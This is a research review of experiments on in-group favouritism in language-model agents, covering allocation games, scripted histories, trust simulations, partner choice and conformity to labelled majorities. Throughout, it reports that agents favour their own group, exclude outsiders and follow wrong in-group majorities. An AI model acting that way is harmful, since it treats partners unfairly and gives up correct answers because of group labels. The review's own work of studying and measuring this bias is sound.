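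### Favouritism or generosity

The costly version brings a complication of its own, because F depends on how much the agent gives away as well as on whom it prefers. If the agent gives G points in total and a share s of them goes to the in-group, then

F = G(2s − 1)

An agent that gives away 4 points and sends 75% of them to its own group has a favouritism score, F, of 2. If it gives away 9 points in the same proportions, F rises to 4.5, although its preference between the groups hasn't changed.

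History also made the agents more generous. Without a history they kept 3.4 to 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model, and with one they kept 0 to 2.8 (Astra and GPT-4.1 nano were exceptions). Part of both the fall in the label effect and the rise in the history effect must therefore come from G.

In the phrase-by-phrase test, agents that could keep points kept about four, and the label effect was about 2.6 points. Of the remaining six points, about 4.3 went to the in-group and 1.7 to the out-group, an in-group share of 72%, although Chen describes the split as almost even. When giving was free, GPT-4.1 mini showed a label effect of 6.23 points, which corresponds to a share of 81%. The label's influence therefore shrinks much less when measured as a share than when measured in points.

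It is harder to tell how much of the history effect is generosity. With a history, Terra gave all ten points to the in-group, an in-group share of 100%. With only a label, its F was 2.25. If it gave away 6.6 points in that condition, the most that any of these models gave without a history, its in-group share was 67%, and history raised the share from 67% to 100%. If it gave away just 2.25 points, the share was already 100%, and history affected only the amount. Reporting s alongside F for each condition would settle this.

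The history effect matters under either reading. An agent that gives up eight more points for its own group after ten rounds of play is behaving very differently, and the designer of a team of agents would want to know that.

The effect also grows with the length of the history. Chen varied the number of rounds from 0 to 20. The effect had nearly reached its maximum in GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra after two rounds (6.6 and 7.4 points), while in GPT-4.1 and o3 it was still growing after ten.

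### Scripted histories

In a live society, the agents produce the history that later influences them. If a model happens to favour its own group in round one, then in round two it will read about groups favouring themselves. To break this loop, Chen replaced the logs with pre-written ones. The tests used the costly version with group labels hidden, so agents had to look up the candidates by name in their logs.

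Four scripts vary what the agents in the log do:

- *Polarised:* each group favours its own members.
- *Egalitarian:* everyone splits 5–5.
- *Counter-norm:* the actor's own group favours the other group.
- *Individual against group:* each group favours its own members, but the in-group candidate has given the actor only 0 to 2 points out of ten every time, and the out-group candidate has given it 8 to 10.

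Two more scripts use the polarised log. One shows the actor only its own past allocations, and the other shows it only everyone else's. The table gives F for seven models.

| Script | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | Terra | Astra | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarised | 5.97 | 6.42 | 8.96 | 5.61 | 7.21 | 5.74 | 0.83 |
| Egalitarian | 1.15 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
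| Counter-norm | −5.04 | −6.44 | −9.01 | −6.72 | −5.44 | −5.91 | −3.23 |
| Individual against group | 4.31 | −1.62 | −8.85 | −7.51 | −0.24 | −4.80 | −4.02 |
| Own record only | 5.07 | 5.36 | 6.33 | 0.23 | 5.23 | 1.61 | −0.28 |
| Others' record only | 4.21 | 5.84 | 8.43 | 4.96 | 6.52 | 3.63 | 0.65 |

Under the counter-norm, all 18 models gave more to the other group. This is good evidence against the explanation that the models were repeating Tajfel's experiment from their training text, since a model doing that would have favoured its own group whatever the log contained.

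The scripts also give a rough estimate of any fixed leaning towards the in-group. If F is the sum of a constant leaning and a response to the log, and the polarised and counter-norm scripts produce equal and opposite responses, then the leaning is the average of the two scores. For GPT-4.1 mini it is (5.97 − 5.04) / 2 = 0.47. Across the fifteen OpenAI models it ranges from −0.56 to 0.64. The response to the log is much larger, at 5 to 9 points, in all of them except GPT-4.1 nano, where it is only about 0.9. The leaning is 0.89 for Haiku and −1.20, or away from the in-group, for Opus.

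In the fourth script, an individual's record conflicts with the behaviour of the groups. The 11 stronger OpenAI models went by the individual's record and gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest gave more to the stingy member of their own group. Some models shifted back towards their own group when shown the labels, with GPT-4.1 moving from −1.62 to about 0.5 and GPT-4o from −1.27 to about 1.4.

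### Conformity, repayment or consistency

Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they have seen in their group. Conformity here is broader than giving up one's own answer for the one others give, because the agent may have had no prior preference. The scripts are also consistent with two other explanations.

One explanation is repayment. In the polarised script, members of the actor's group have presumably been generous to the actor, and outsiders less so. An agent that only repays whoever was kind to it would produce positive scores there, negative scores in the fourth script, and probably negative ones under the counter-norm. The best evidence against this as a full explanation comes from the live societies, where Chen introduced two labelled strangers, one per group, who had never given anyone anything and so were owed no repayment. GPT-4.1 mini's history effect towards them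 was 3.49 points, nearly as large as the 3.77 towards agents it knew.

The other explanation is that agents try to stay consistent with their own past choices. In five of the fifteen OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 mini, the actor's own record alone produced more favouritism than the record of everyone else. A log of only the actor's own decisions contains no group behaviour to conform to. These agents seem to treat their earlier choices as a guide to what to do next, as language models often do with any pattern in their prompt.

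Astra shows conformity to others most clearly. It scored 0.23 when shown only its own supposed favouritism and 4.96 when shown only that of others.

### Models that split evenly until the log shows otherwise

In the live societies, Astra divided the points 5–5 in 590 of 592 replies, but when given a polarised scripted log, it favoured its own group by 5.61 points. Its even splits depended on the history it read. In the live societies that history was egalitarian, because every other agent was also Astra and also opened with 5–5. An evaluator who saw only those replies would wrongly conclude that Astra had no group bias. Sonnet 5.5 behaved in the same way.

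Opus 5.5 also split evenly in live play, but it copied generosity towards the other group much more readily than favouritism towards its own. A polarised log moved it by only 0.83, whereas the counter-norm moved it to −3.23.

A society made of copies of one model can't reveal this kind of dependence. In a mixed team, an Astra agent might meet partners that favour their own group from the first round, and the scripted results suggest it would soon do the same. Chen didn't test mixed-model societies, so we don't know whether a few such partners would be enough to cause this.

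### Betrayal, scandal and a change of group

If agents follow what their group does, their behaviour should change in predictable ways when the group does something new. Chen tested this by adding scripted rounds to real histories.

In one script, two members of the agent's own group target it for five rounds while the rest go along. With 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agent then gave far less to uninvolved members of its group. Most models kept 8 or 9 of the 10 points instead of giving them to the other group. Chen compared three ways of repairing the damage. With Terra, in-group favouritism many rounds later was 2.3 when nobody did anything, 6.1 after the two offenders apologised, 6.9 after they returned the points, and 9.3 after the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them.

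Chen thinks the reprimand works because it signals the group's norms. Individual reputation could also explain the result. The members who issue a reprimand have taken the victim's side, and if they are also the ones who can receive points in the later test, the agent may be rewarding them personally.

The agents generally did not hold one member's cheating against the rest of the group. When a member cheated in a tournament, 14 of the 15 models gave that member nothing, while favouritism towards uninvolved members changed by less than one point on 14 models. Chen had also expected agents to become more generous to the whole group when a winner shared the prize, but they did not. Chen's explanation is that one act changes a person's reputation, but a norm requires repeated behaviour. This is plausible, but Chen proposed it after seeing the result, so it needs a test in which several members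 share their prizes.

The clearest way to separate the effect of labels from that of reputations is to move an agent to another group. After the move, the agent chose between two strangers, one with its old group's label and one with its new group's. It favoured the new label on 14 of 15 models. Luna also favoured the new label when choosing between strangers, but it kept paying members of its old group who had treated it well, judging agents it knew by their record rather than their label.

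### How far the results depend on wording

Chen repeated both versions of the task in four wordings: the original, plain prose, a compressed list of keys and values, and a version that used "team" instead of "group". In the costless version, the label effect varied by 3 to 5 points between wordings, and the word "team" alone pushed GPT-5.4 and Terra to the maximum of 10.

The label result held up better in the costly version, where the effect stayed small in every wording. The history effect was less stable, varying by 2 points or less on only seven of fifteen models. Putting the prompt in plain prose eliminated it on GPT-4.1 mini, where it fell from 3.77 to −0.10. That model's clear contrast between the two versions therefore depends on how Chen laid out the prompt. On nine stronger models the history effect stayed above 2 points in every wording, and Chen limits the strong form of the claim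 to them.

Other details of the prompt also affect favouritism. In an experiment that gave the agents different amounts of wealth, GPT-4.1 mini's favouritism was 6.7 points when the prompt omitted the amounts and 4.0 points when it showed them beside each name.

### Lee's 500-turn simulations

Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, had already studied labelled agents that interact repeatedly. The simulation has twenty agents, half labelled Kappa and half Tilon, and runs for 500 turns. In each turn, one agent meets a randomly chosen partner and decides whether to compliment it, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise.

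Each agent has a trust score for every other agent, which starts at 0.5 and can range from 0 to 1. A fixed rule changes the scores after each action. For example, a compliment raises each agent's trust in the other by 0.15, and a neutral reply changes nothing. Each prompt includes the agent's trust scores. Lee ran the simulation 20 times per condition on six open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters.

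With visible labels, agents in all six models ended up trusting their own group more than the other, by between 0.014 (OLMo) and 0.100 (Qwen3). Llama agents complimented in-group partners 11.9 percentage points more often than out-group partners and were more often neutral towards out-group partners. None of the models criticised or gossiped more when labels were visible. Lee points out that an auditor who only counts the types of action would miss the bias, because the bias is in who receives each action.

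When Lee hid the labels from the start, the difference in trust was below 0.008 in either direction. This is a useful check that nothing else in the simulation separates the groups, but it is weak evidence about bias because the prompt never gave the partner's group, so the agent could not favour it.

In Chen's terms, Lee's result looks mostly like a label effect in a costless task, because an agent gives up nothing by complimenting another. Lee reproduces two consecutive turns in which a Kappa agent running on Qwen3 meets a Tilon agent and then another Kappa agent. Its trust in both is 0.50, but it greets the first neutrally and compliments the second.

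The agents also share little history over the 500 turns, because 20 agents form 190 pairs and each pair meets only 2.6 times on average. Simple addition is enough to produce the final trust gaps, without the feedback loop Lee describes, in which small differences compound. In Qwen3, the average action added 0.054 more trust when the partner was in the same group. Over 2.6 meetings that adds up to 0.14, which is more than the observed gap of 0.100, perhaps because trust can't rise above 1. The same calculation gives more than the observed gap in the other five models. Feedback could still have widened the gap per action as the run went on, since 0.054 is an average over all turns. Rerunning the simulation with the displayed trust scores frozen at 0.5 would measure how much feedback widened it.

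One of Lee's conditions introduces scarcity by letting each agent cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in ten of its own turns. The average trust gap was lower with this limit than without it in all six models. This resembles Chen's finding that a cost weakens the label effect, but the limit is not equivalent to a cost, because compliments remained unlimited and an agent gained nothing by saving its budget. Llama rarely used the limited actions even without the limit, yet its trust gap fell from 0.033 to 0.009, so mentioning a budget in the prompt may have been enough to change its behaviour.

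Lee's second study, *Toward a Social Psychology of AI* (2026), is closer to Tajfel's original. According to Chen, it sorts agents into arbitrary groups and has them make a single allocation, at no loss to themselves, to peers they have never dealt with. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, cite it as showing that arbitrary groups reproduce the human effect. This design can show that a label is enough to produce favouritism when agents lose nothing by it, but not what they would do if they had to give something up or had already seen how their group behaves.

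### Hidden labels and familiar names

If an agent plays ten rounds with visible labels and still favours its own group when the experimenter removes the labels from the next decision, its bias has not necessarily become independent of the label. The agent's log still contains the information that A3 is on the Blue team and has been generous, and the agent can recognise A3 by name.

Chen's alias control tests this by giving the two candidates new random handles while leaving the log unchanged. With labels hidden, the new handles reduced favouritism to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. It fell by 5.9 points on GPT-4.1 and 10.0 on Luna, and from 6.58 to 0.11 on Haiku. With labels visible, the new handles made almost no difference on 11 of the 15 models and changed favouritism by at most 1.4 points on the rest. An agent can therefore favour its group if it has either the label or a familiar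 name to go by, but with neither, it has no basis for doing so.

This result is partly built into the design, because an agent that sees two unknown handles without labels can't tell which belongs to its own group. The control still shows that favouritism with hidden labels isn't evidence of a lasting preference for the group, since recognising individuals is enough to produce it, but agents could have such a preference anyway.

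Chen presents the alias control as a reply to Lee, who, according to Chen, interpreted bias that persists after labels are hidden as a group bias that audits miss. The May 2026 version of Lee's simulations contains no such result. Its labels are either visible or hidden for the whole run, and its warning about audits concerns how actions are counted. For experiments that do remove labels partway through, the alias control is a sound objection to interpreting the remaining bias as group bias, but it does not affect Lee's finding about visible labels.

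To apply the control to Lee's simulation, an experimenter could remove the labels after 250 turns and, in half of the runs, also give every agent a new name. However, the prompt lists a trust score beside each name, and in-group partners would have higher scores by then. Unless the experimenter also reset the scores, agents could keep treating their old group better just by favoring partners with higher scores.

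## Separating exclusion of strangers from favour to insiders

A neutral baseline splits the gap between how an agent treats insiders and outsiders into two parts:

- favour = treatment of insiders − treatment of neutral partners
- exclusion = treatment of neutral partners − treatment of outsiders

Here are two invented agents with the same gap of 40 percentage points.

| Agent | Helps insiders | Helps neutral partners | Helps outsiders | Favour | Exclusion |
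|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40 | 0 |
| B | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0 | 40 |

The two agents need different remedies. Suppose that hiding all group labels makes both agents treat every partner as neutral. Agent A will then help its own group half as often, and outsiders no more often than before. Agent B will help outsiders twice as often, and its own group as often as before.

Hostility to strangers and favour to insiders can also change independently. Hu and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions wrote less hostile sentences about out-groups than untuned models did, but were no less positive about in-groups.

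### A third group as the baseline

Abbink and Harris (2019), in *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups*, used these definitions in an experiment with students in Bangkok. Each student divided 15,000 baht (about $500) among themselves and three groups: supporters of the Red Shirts, supporters of the rival Yellow Shirts, and people who supported neither movement. In a control version, the researchers called the first two groups A and B, and described the third as people who belonged to neither.

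| Student's group | Gave own group more than neutrals | Gave other group less than neutrals | Gave other group more than neutrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow Shirts | 66% | 52% | 7% |
| Red Shirts | 56% | 45% | 6% |
| Group A | 58% | 8% | 20% |
| Group B | 54% | 5% | 15% |

Many supporters of the rival movements favoured their own side and also gave the other side less than they gave neutrals. Students given meaningless group labels favoured their own group too, but rarely gave the other group less than they gave neutrals. The students' behaviour agrees with a 2014 meta-analysis of 212 studies, cited by Abbink and Harris, in which people typically cooperated with out-group members no less than with strangers whose group they didn't know.

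The last column shows a weakness of this baseline. In groups A and B, students who gave more to the other group than to the neutrals outnumbered those who gave it less. They may have treated "neither" as a third, less deserving group. The real neutrals also favoured one another. An agent experiment that uses a third colour as its neutral condition could have the same problem, because the actor may treat that colour as another out-group.

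### Neutral partners that may pass for human

An alternative is to give no group information. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) describes such a condition, which removes the descriptions of both peers but keeps their opinions.

Developers train language models largely to answer people, so an agent may take an unlabelled partner for a person. That would matter if agents treat people better than other agents, and Soffer and colleagues found that models do not discount human majorities the way they discount out-group majorities.

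Suppose agent B helps people 90% of the time and AI agents of unknown group 40% of the time. If it takes an unlabelled partner for a person in 80% of cases, it will help 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80% of unlabelled partners. If it also helps AI outsiders 40% of the time, the experiment will report 40 points of exclusion, even though B treats them the same as AI agents of unknown group.

An experimenter can reduce this risk by stating in every condition that all partners are AI agents and varying only the prompt's description of their group. It would also help to have the actor estimate the probability that at least one of its counterparts is a real person, as in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*.

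### Exclusion without hostility

The hidden-label runs of Lee's simulation can serve as a neutral baseline. Lee published the average trust within and between groups for Falcon agents.

| Labels | Trust in own group | Trust in other group |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0.670 | 0.672 |
| Visible | 0.670 | 0.624 |

Favour to insiders is zero and exclusion of outsiders is 0.048, so on these figures exclusion accounts for the whole gap. Falcon agents gave neutral replies to outsiders 13.8 percentage points more often than to insiders, but did not criticise or gossip more. Trust in outsiders still rose from its starting value of 0.5, but by less than when labels were hidden.

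This calculation assumes that the labels affect agents only by telling them who belongs to which group. But the labels also bring up groups in every prompt, which could make agents more reserved towards everyone. If that lowered all trust by about 0.023, and agents then favoured insiders by 0.023 and penalised outsiders by 0.023, the results would be almost the same. Falcon gave about 9 percentage points fewer compliments overall when labels were visible, and more neutral replies instead, but that would be expected with or without general reserve. Showing the actor its partners' labels while giving it no label of its own would help measure any general reserve.

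The hidden-label baseline also can't be used for Lee's scarcity condition, where trust was 0.654 for insiders and 0.611 for outsiders. Both figures are below the hidden-label values, but Lee did not run scarcity with hidden labels, so the budget alone could have lowered trust in everyone.

### Crossing familiarity with group

An experiment can separate the effect of being unfamiliar from the effect of belonging to another group by using four kinds of partner: familiar and unfamiliar members of the agent's own group, and familiar and unfamiliar members of another group. The next two hypothetical agents show why all four are necessary.

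| Agent | Known insider | Known outsider | New insider | New outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 70% | 30% |

An experiment that compared only known insiders with new outsiders would find a 50-point gap for both agents. In the full design, C helps outsiders 20 points less than insiders with the same history, and new partners 30 points less than known partners from the same group. D ignores the label for known partners but helps new outsiders 40 points less than new insiders. D seems to use the label as a substitute for a record, so showing it a newcomer's past work might remove most of the bias. That would help less with C, which helps even known outsiders less than known insiders.

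Some of Chen's models behaved rather like D, since they used labels to choose between strangers but let a known individual's record override its group. Chen's choice between two labelled strangers provides data for the two right-hand cells. It can show whether the label matters among strangers, but not whether strangers receive less than known individuals.

Experiments also have to separate familiarity from reputation. If every known partner has been helpful, an actor that prefers known partners may just be relying on evidence of helpfulness. Chen's alias control can help distinguish these explanations. The experimenter can present the same agent under its old name or a new one, keeping its group label visible, and repeat the comparison with partners whose records are good, mixed and poor. An actor that avoids unfamiliar partners as such should prefer the old name even when the record is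 mixed, while one that relies on evidence should prefer the new name when the record is poor.

Adding unlabelled partners, both known and new, would give separate estimates of favour and exclusion at each level of familiarity.

### Payoff matrices with different exchange rates

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* uses a method closer to Tajfel's original. It simulates 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, with 32 in each of two arbitrary groups. An agent allocates points to two others by choosing one of 13 columns, each of which sets how many points both recipients get. Low columns favour the recipient in the top row, high columns favour the recipient in the bottom row, and column 7 gives both the same number of points.

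The three matrices differ in what the outsider loses when the insider gains. The table shows the payoffs when the top row belongs to an insider and the bottom row to an outsider.

| Matrix | Insider's gain and outsider's loss per column | Column 1 (insider, outsider) | Column 7 (insider, outsider) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 2 and 4 | 12, −21 | 0, 0 |
| Equal-penalty | 1 and 1 | 18, 6 | 12, 12 |
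| Half-penalty | 4 and 2 | 19, −14 | −2, −2 |

In the equal-penalty matrix, giving the insider more leaves the total unchanged, so the choice only affects how the total is divided. Any preference for the insider is a reason to give them more, and a wish for equality is a reason to choose the middle option.

In the double-penalty matrix, favouring the insider lowers the two people's combined payoff, which is 0 in column 7 and −9 in column 1. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of their points would choose a column below 6 only if it gave the outsider's points less than half the weight of the insider's.

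The half-penalty matrix has the opposite incentive. The total is −4 points in column 7 but 5 points in either end column, so an agent that wants to hand out as many points as possible would choose an end even if it had no preference between groups. The label might then affect only which end it chooses. A strong shift in this matrix is therefore weaker evidence of ill will than the same shift in the double-penalty matrix.

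For each matrix, the experiment compares the choice between an insider and an outsider with two baselines. One is the average column chosen when both targets are insiders, and the other is the average when both are outsiders.

| Matrix | Two insiders | Two outsiders | One of each | One of each, outsider described as human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 6.78 | 6.72 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal-penalty | 6.84 | 6.88 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
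| Half-penalty | 6.78 | 6.47 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

Agents favoured the insider in all three matrices, most strongly where the outsider lost least. Because the insider was in the top row of all three, a preference for that row could also have shifted the agents' choices, but the baselines show very little such preference. The bias also persisted when the researchers swapped the rows of the equal-penalty matrix.

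The averages can still hide different patterns of choice. In the half-penalty matrix, agents that split their choices evenly between columns 1 and 13 would average 7, the same as agents that always chose the middle column. The published example of an agent that chose column 7 in both baselines suggests that at least some agents were choosing equality, but only the full distribution of choices could show how many did.

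These baselines do not separate favour from exclusion. A column number measures how an agent divides points between two people, not how generous it is to both, so an agent that cares a lot about insiders and not at all about outsiders could still choose column 7 in both baselines. With one target from each group, every gain for the insider comes with a loss for the outsider. Doubling the weight on the insider's points therefore produces the same choice as halving the weight on the outsider's. The matrices measure only the ratio between these weights, although the paper describes the results as both favouritism and derogation.

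The same matrices could measure favour and exclusion separately if experimenters used different pairs of targets. They would pair an insider with an unlabelled agent to measure favour, and an unlabelled agent with an outsider to measure exclusion.

Two features of the task may have increased the bias. Agents read in the prompt that their own outcome depends on how others allocate points, so an agent might favour its group because it expects the same in return. Agents also store written reflections on their choices in memory, and their choices increasingly favoured the insider during the experiment. Like several of Chen's models, they may have been following their own earlier decisions.

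### Why the bias vanished with human outsiders

In another version, all 64 agents belonged to one group and read that the other group consisted entirely of humans. The average choice returned to the middle, and none of the differences from the baselines was significant.

The researchers propose that models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, which holds back the bias when an agent recognises its partner as human. This is plausible, but the bias may also have disappeared because the human version removed the arbitrary label. The prompt has one field for each target's group or role, and "human" may have replaced "Group B" there.

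It is also unclear what agents in the original version believed about the outsiders. Their profiles described them as middle-school boarders with names, ages and interests, and their targets were also "students", so they may already have imagined the outsiders as human children. If so, the word "human" added little information about the outsiders, and may have affected agents by signalling that the experiment was about how AI treats people.

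Agents could still favour insiders when the gap is zero. They might favour both their own group and humans, so that the two preferences cancel out when an AI insider competes with a human outsider. An experiment could test this by separately varying whether recipients are insiders and whether they are human. Agents should treat human insiders better than human outsiders if the two preferences cancel out, but equally if a fairness norm suppresses the bias.

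### Measuring who never gets chosen

In many systems, exclusion would mean never being picked for a job. *Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly. A host agent read a task and chose one partner from six candidates. It had been told that they were identical in capability, tools, knowledge, speed and cost. The candidates differed only in a short personality description. Five were each high on one trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism), and the sixth was balanced. Names and list order were random, and every agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

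In 150 trials, hosts with no assigned personality chose the conscientious candidate 103 times, the open one 33 times and the neurotic one 14 times. In another 225 trials, the hosts had assigned personalities. Over all 375 trials, hosts chose the extraverted candidate three times, the balanced one once and the agreeable one never. If they had chosen at random, they would have picked each candidate about 62 times.

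Hosts did not exclude candidates for being different from themselves. Agreeable hosts never chose the agreeable candidate, and extraverted hosts never chose the extraverted one. The researchers report that hosts chose a partner like themselves in 11.1% of trials, below the 16.7% expected by chance. Hosts with no personality are a better baseline than chance, because some candidates suited the tasks better than others. Averaged over the five traits, those hosts chose the candidate with a given trait 20% of the time.

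Nearly all of the shortfall comes from conscientious hosts, which chose a conscientious partner in 28.9% of trials, compared with 68.7% for hosts without a personality. The other four kinds of host chose a partner with their own personality in 6.7% of trials, close to the 7.8% expected from the same baseline. The reasons conscientious hosts gave suggest that they wanted a partner who would add something they lacked.

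*Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) reports the opposite preference. Models that chose links in a growing network favoured nodes with similar attributes, although they also tended to link to the best-connected ones. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues' hosts needed someone for a particular job. The format of the choice also matters. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a menu of labelled candidates naturally leads agents to choose by label, whereas agents that meet in open conversation respond to what others express and how they express it.

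Letting each host choose only one candidate also exaggerates small preferences. A candidate that every host considers almost as good as the winner gets no more work than one that every host considers useless. Having hosts rank all six candidates or choose three would distinguish these cases. The balanced candidate was chosen only once, which is another reason to be careful with neutral baselines, because a partner with no distinguishing feature may lose to anyone whose description fits the task.

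An experimenter could test for exclusion of strangers by varying whether candidates are known or new and whether they are insiders or outsiders, in all four combinations, instead of varying their personalities. Showing hosts that the candidates did equally well on the same sample task would be a stronger control than telling them the candidates are equally capable. Telling them may not be enough, since Wang and colleagues' hosts still treated personality as a sign of who would do the job well.

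### Newcomers with different aims or abilities

Adding a newcomer to an established group seems like a natural way to test exclusion. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind in a simulation of shared resources. In one scenario, agents decide each month how much fish to take from a lake and then discuss the results. The remaining stock doubles each month, up to 100 tons, but the fishery collapses if the stock falls below five tons. A run survives if the resource lasts 12 months.

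Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a sustainable practice before a fifth joined without having seen their history. Across three scenarios with five runs each, five runs survived (33.3%), compared with eight (53.3%) in the standard setup, a difference of only three runs. The average survival time fell from 9.3 months to 6.6.

However, the researchers had instructed the newcomer to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of others, because they wanted to test whether cooperation withstands a selfish arrival. The newcomer therefore differed from the established agents in its aims as well as its history. If they had treated it badly, they could have been responding to its overfishing. The outcomes also describe the health of the resource and the division of the harvest, not whether the group excluded anyone. In one published run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take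 less, which is closer to integration than exclusion.

A test of exclusion would vary separately whether an agent is new and whether it is selfish. Some groups would receive a newcomer with the same instructions as everyone else, and others a selfish newcomer. In further groups, an existing member would either stay cooperative or turn selfish. The established agents would also need something to withhold, such as a share of the catch. Measuring how newcomers behave requires a comparison too. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) compares a newcomer paired with an established partner to agents in pairs where both are new.

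*Holos* (2026) reports a simulated market that one excellent agent and one weak agent entered halfway through. The excellent agent quickly gained credit and received far more work than the others, while the weak one received little. A lack of history therefore did not keep a strong agent out. But the experiment didn't compare a newcomer with an established agent of equal ability, so it can't show whether being new reduced the work either newcomer received.

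The removal game of Del Giudice and colleagues comes closer to ostracism, but every agent must name someone to remove in every round. A vote against an outsider therefore shows which agent the voter would prefer to remove, but it doesn't show whether the voter would remove anyone if it could abstain.

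## Conformity to in-group and out-group majorities

An agent can exclude a partner just by giving its answers less weight. Conformity experiments test for this by having several peers give the same wrong answer and varying only which group the peers belong to.

### One trial and the conformity rate

In each of Soffer and colleagues' trials, the agent first answers a multiple-choice question alone. If it answers correctly, it gets the same question in a new conversation, along with the answers of seven other participants. The researchers wrote these answers in advance, and each is a single letter with no explanation. In one example, the agent must classify a student's proposal about plant growth. The correct option is B, "as a hypothesis", but all seven participants answer C, "as a theory".

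To create groups, the researchers add a statement about group membership to the agent's instructions and a label such as "AI assistant" beside each participant's number. The rest of the prompt stays the same, word for word. The outcome is

conformity rate = (trials in which the agent adopts the majority's wrong answer) / (trials in which it had answered correctly alone)

An agent that switches to a different wrong option counts only in the denominator.

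Without knowing how an agent answers alone, an experimenter would mistake ordinary errors for conformity. Suppose an agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly alone, and on 10 of the other 40 it picks the same wrong option that the majority will later give. If it then switches to the majority's answer on 6 of the 60, its conformity rate is 10%. An experimenter who saw only the final answers could count 16 matches in 100, but could not separate the 6 switches from the 10 errors the agent had already made alone.

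Some of the correct answers an agent gives alone are lucky guesses, which it has little reason to keep. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, ran a similar test without group labels on 23 open-weight models. They estimate that guesses make up about 12% of correct answers on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and up to 57% on the much harder GPQA. When four peers agreed on a wrong answer, the conformity rate on MMLU was 22.8%. It fell to 14.7% when the researchers counted only answers that the model had also kept against a single wrong peer. That filter removes guesses, but it also removes known answers that a model gives up easily, so the rate for known answers probably lies between the two.

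Answers can also change without pressure. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) asked four small models to reconsider a question after six peers all said they were unsure. The models changed 25.3% of their answers overall, ranging from 7.4% for Qwen to 44.3% for Mistral. This is less of a problem for Soffer and colleagues because their agents never see their first answer and their measure counts only switches to the majority's option. In their data, 4.4% of responses went to another wrong option. If such errors spread evenly, about 2% of answers to a four-option question would match the majority by chance.

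Conformity rates also depend heavily on the questions. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, models followed the wrong majority 71.0% of the time on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options. Comparing labels within one experiment is therefore more informative than comparing rates between experiments.

### Three kinds of group

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen from 2024 and early 2025, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks were a text version of Asch's line task, four tests of knowledge and four of multi-step reasoning. Without group labels, the average conformity rate was 13.3%. The table shows how the rate changed with group labels, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

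| Kind of group | In-group majority | Change | Out-group majority | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 16.4% | +3.1 (0.3 to 6.0) | 4.2% | −9.1 (−13.3 to −4.9) |
| AI and humans | 17.4% | +4.2 (1.4 to 7.0) | 11.8% | −1.4 (−4.4 to 1.5) |
| Model families | 16.4% | +3.1 (−0.5 to 6.7) | 6.9% | −6.4 (−10.6 to −2.2) |
| Average | 16.7% | +3.5 (0.6 to 6.3) | 7.6% | −5.6 (−9.1 to −2.2) |

In these figures, exclusion of the out-group is larger than favour toward the in-group, especially with colour labels. An out-group majority with a meaningless colour label had very little influence, since 4.2% is not far above the 2% that chance might produce.

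How much of the gap is favour and how much is exclusion depends on the baseline, though, and agents may take unlabelled participants for people, since they followed the unlabelled majority about as often as the human one (13.3% and 11.8%). A better baseline for model families would be AI participants of no stated family. The study's closest condition is the majority labelled "AI assistant", which agents followed 17.4% of the time. Against this baseline, agents conform no more to a majority from their own family, and the whole gap comes from their following the GPT majority 10.5 percentage points less often. But 17.4% is itself an in-group rate, because the prompt contrasts AI assistants with humans, so the division remains uncertain.

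The gap between in-group and out-group majorities doesn't depend on the baseline. It is 12.2 points for colours, 9.5 for model families and 5.6 for AI versus humans, and all three are clearly different from zero.

Swapping blue and green made almost no difference. Over all trials, agents followed in-group majorities 14.1% of the time as members of Group Blue and 14.4% as members of Group Green. They followed out-group majorities 3.4% and 2.9% of the time, respectively.

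When the groups are model families, GPT's reputation may still account for part of the drop. The researchers could have controlled for this by using Llama, Gemma and Qwen as out-groups for one another.

The statistical significance of the own-family effect also depends on one model. Ten of the 12 models followed a majority from their own family more often than an unlabelled majority, but the average rise of 3.1 points was not significant (p = 0.086). Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, followed unlabelled majorities 40.8% of the time, while no other model exceeded 16.9%, and it conformed less with every label than without one. Excluding it raises the average increase to 4.4 points (p = 0.0017), which implies that Llama-3.2-3B followed own-family majorities about 12 points less often than unlabelled ones.

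It may be reasonable to exclude a model that reacts this way to any label. But Soffer and colleagues report results without it only for the in-group effects, and it may also inflate the out-group drop because it started from a much higher level than the others.

### A correct ally

In the ally conditions, the fourth of the seven participants gives the correct answer and the other six give the same wrong one. The table shows conformity to the wrong answer, averaged over the three kinds of group.

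| Wrong majority | No ally | In-group ally | Out-group ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Out-group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Conformity to the majority's wrong answer did not change significantly when an agent from the majority's own group gave the correct answer. It rose by 4.6 points when an out-group agent gave the correct answer against an in-group majority, and fell by 2.5 points when an in-group agent did so against an out-group majority.

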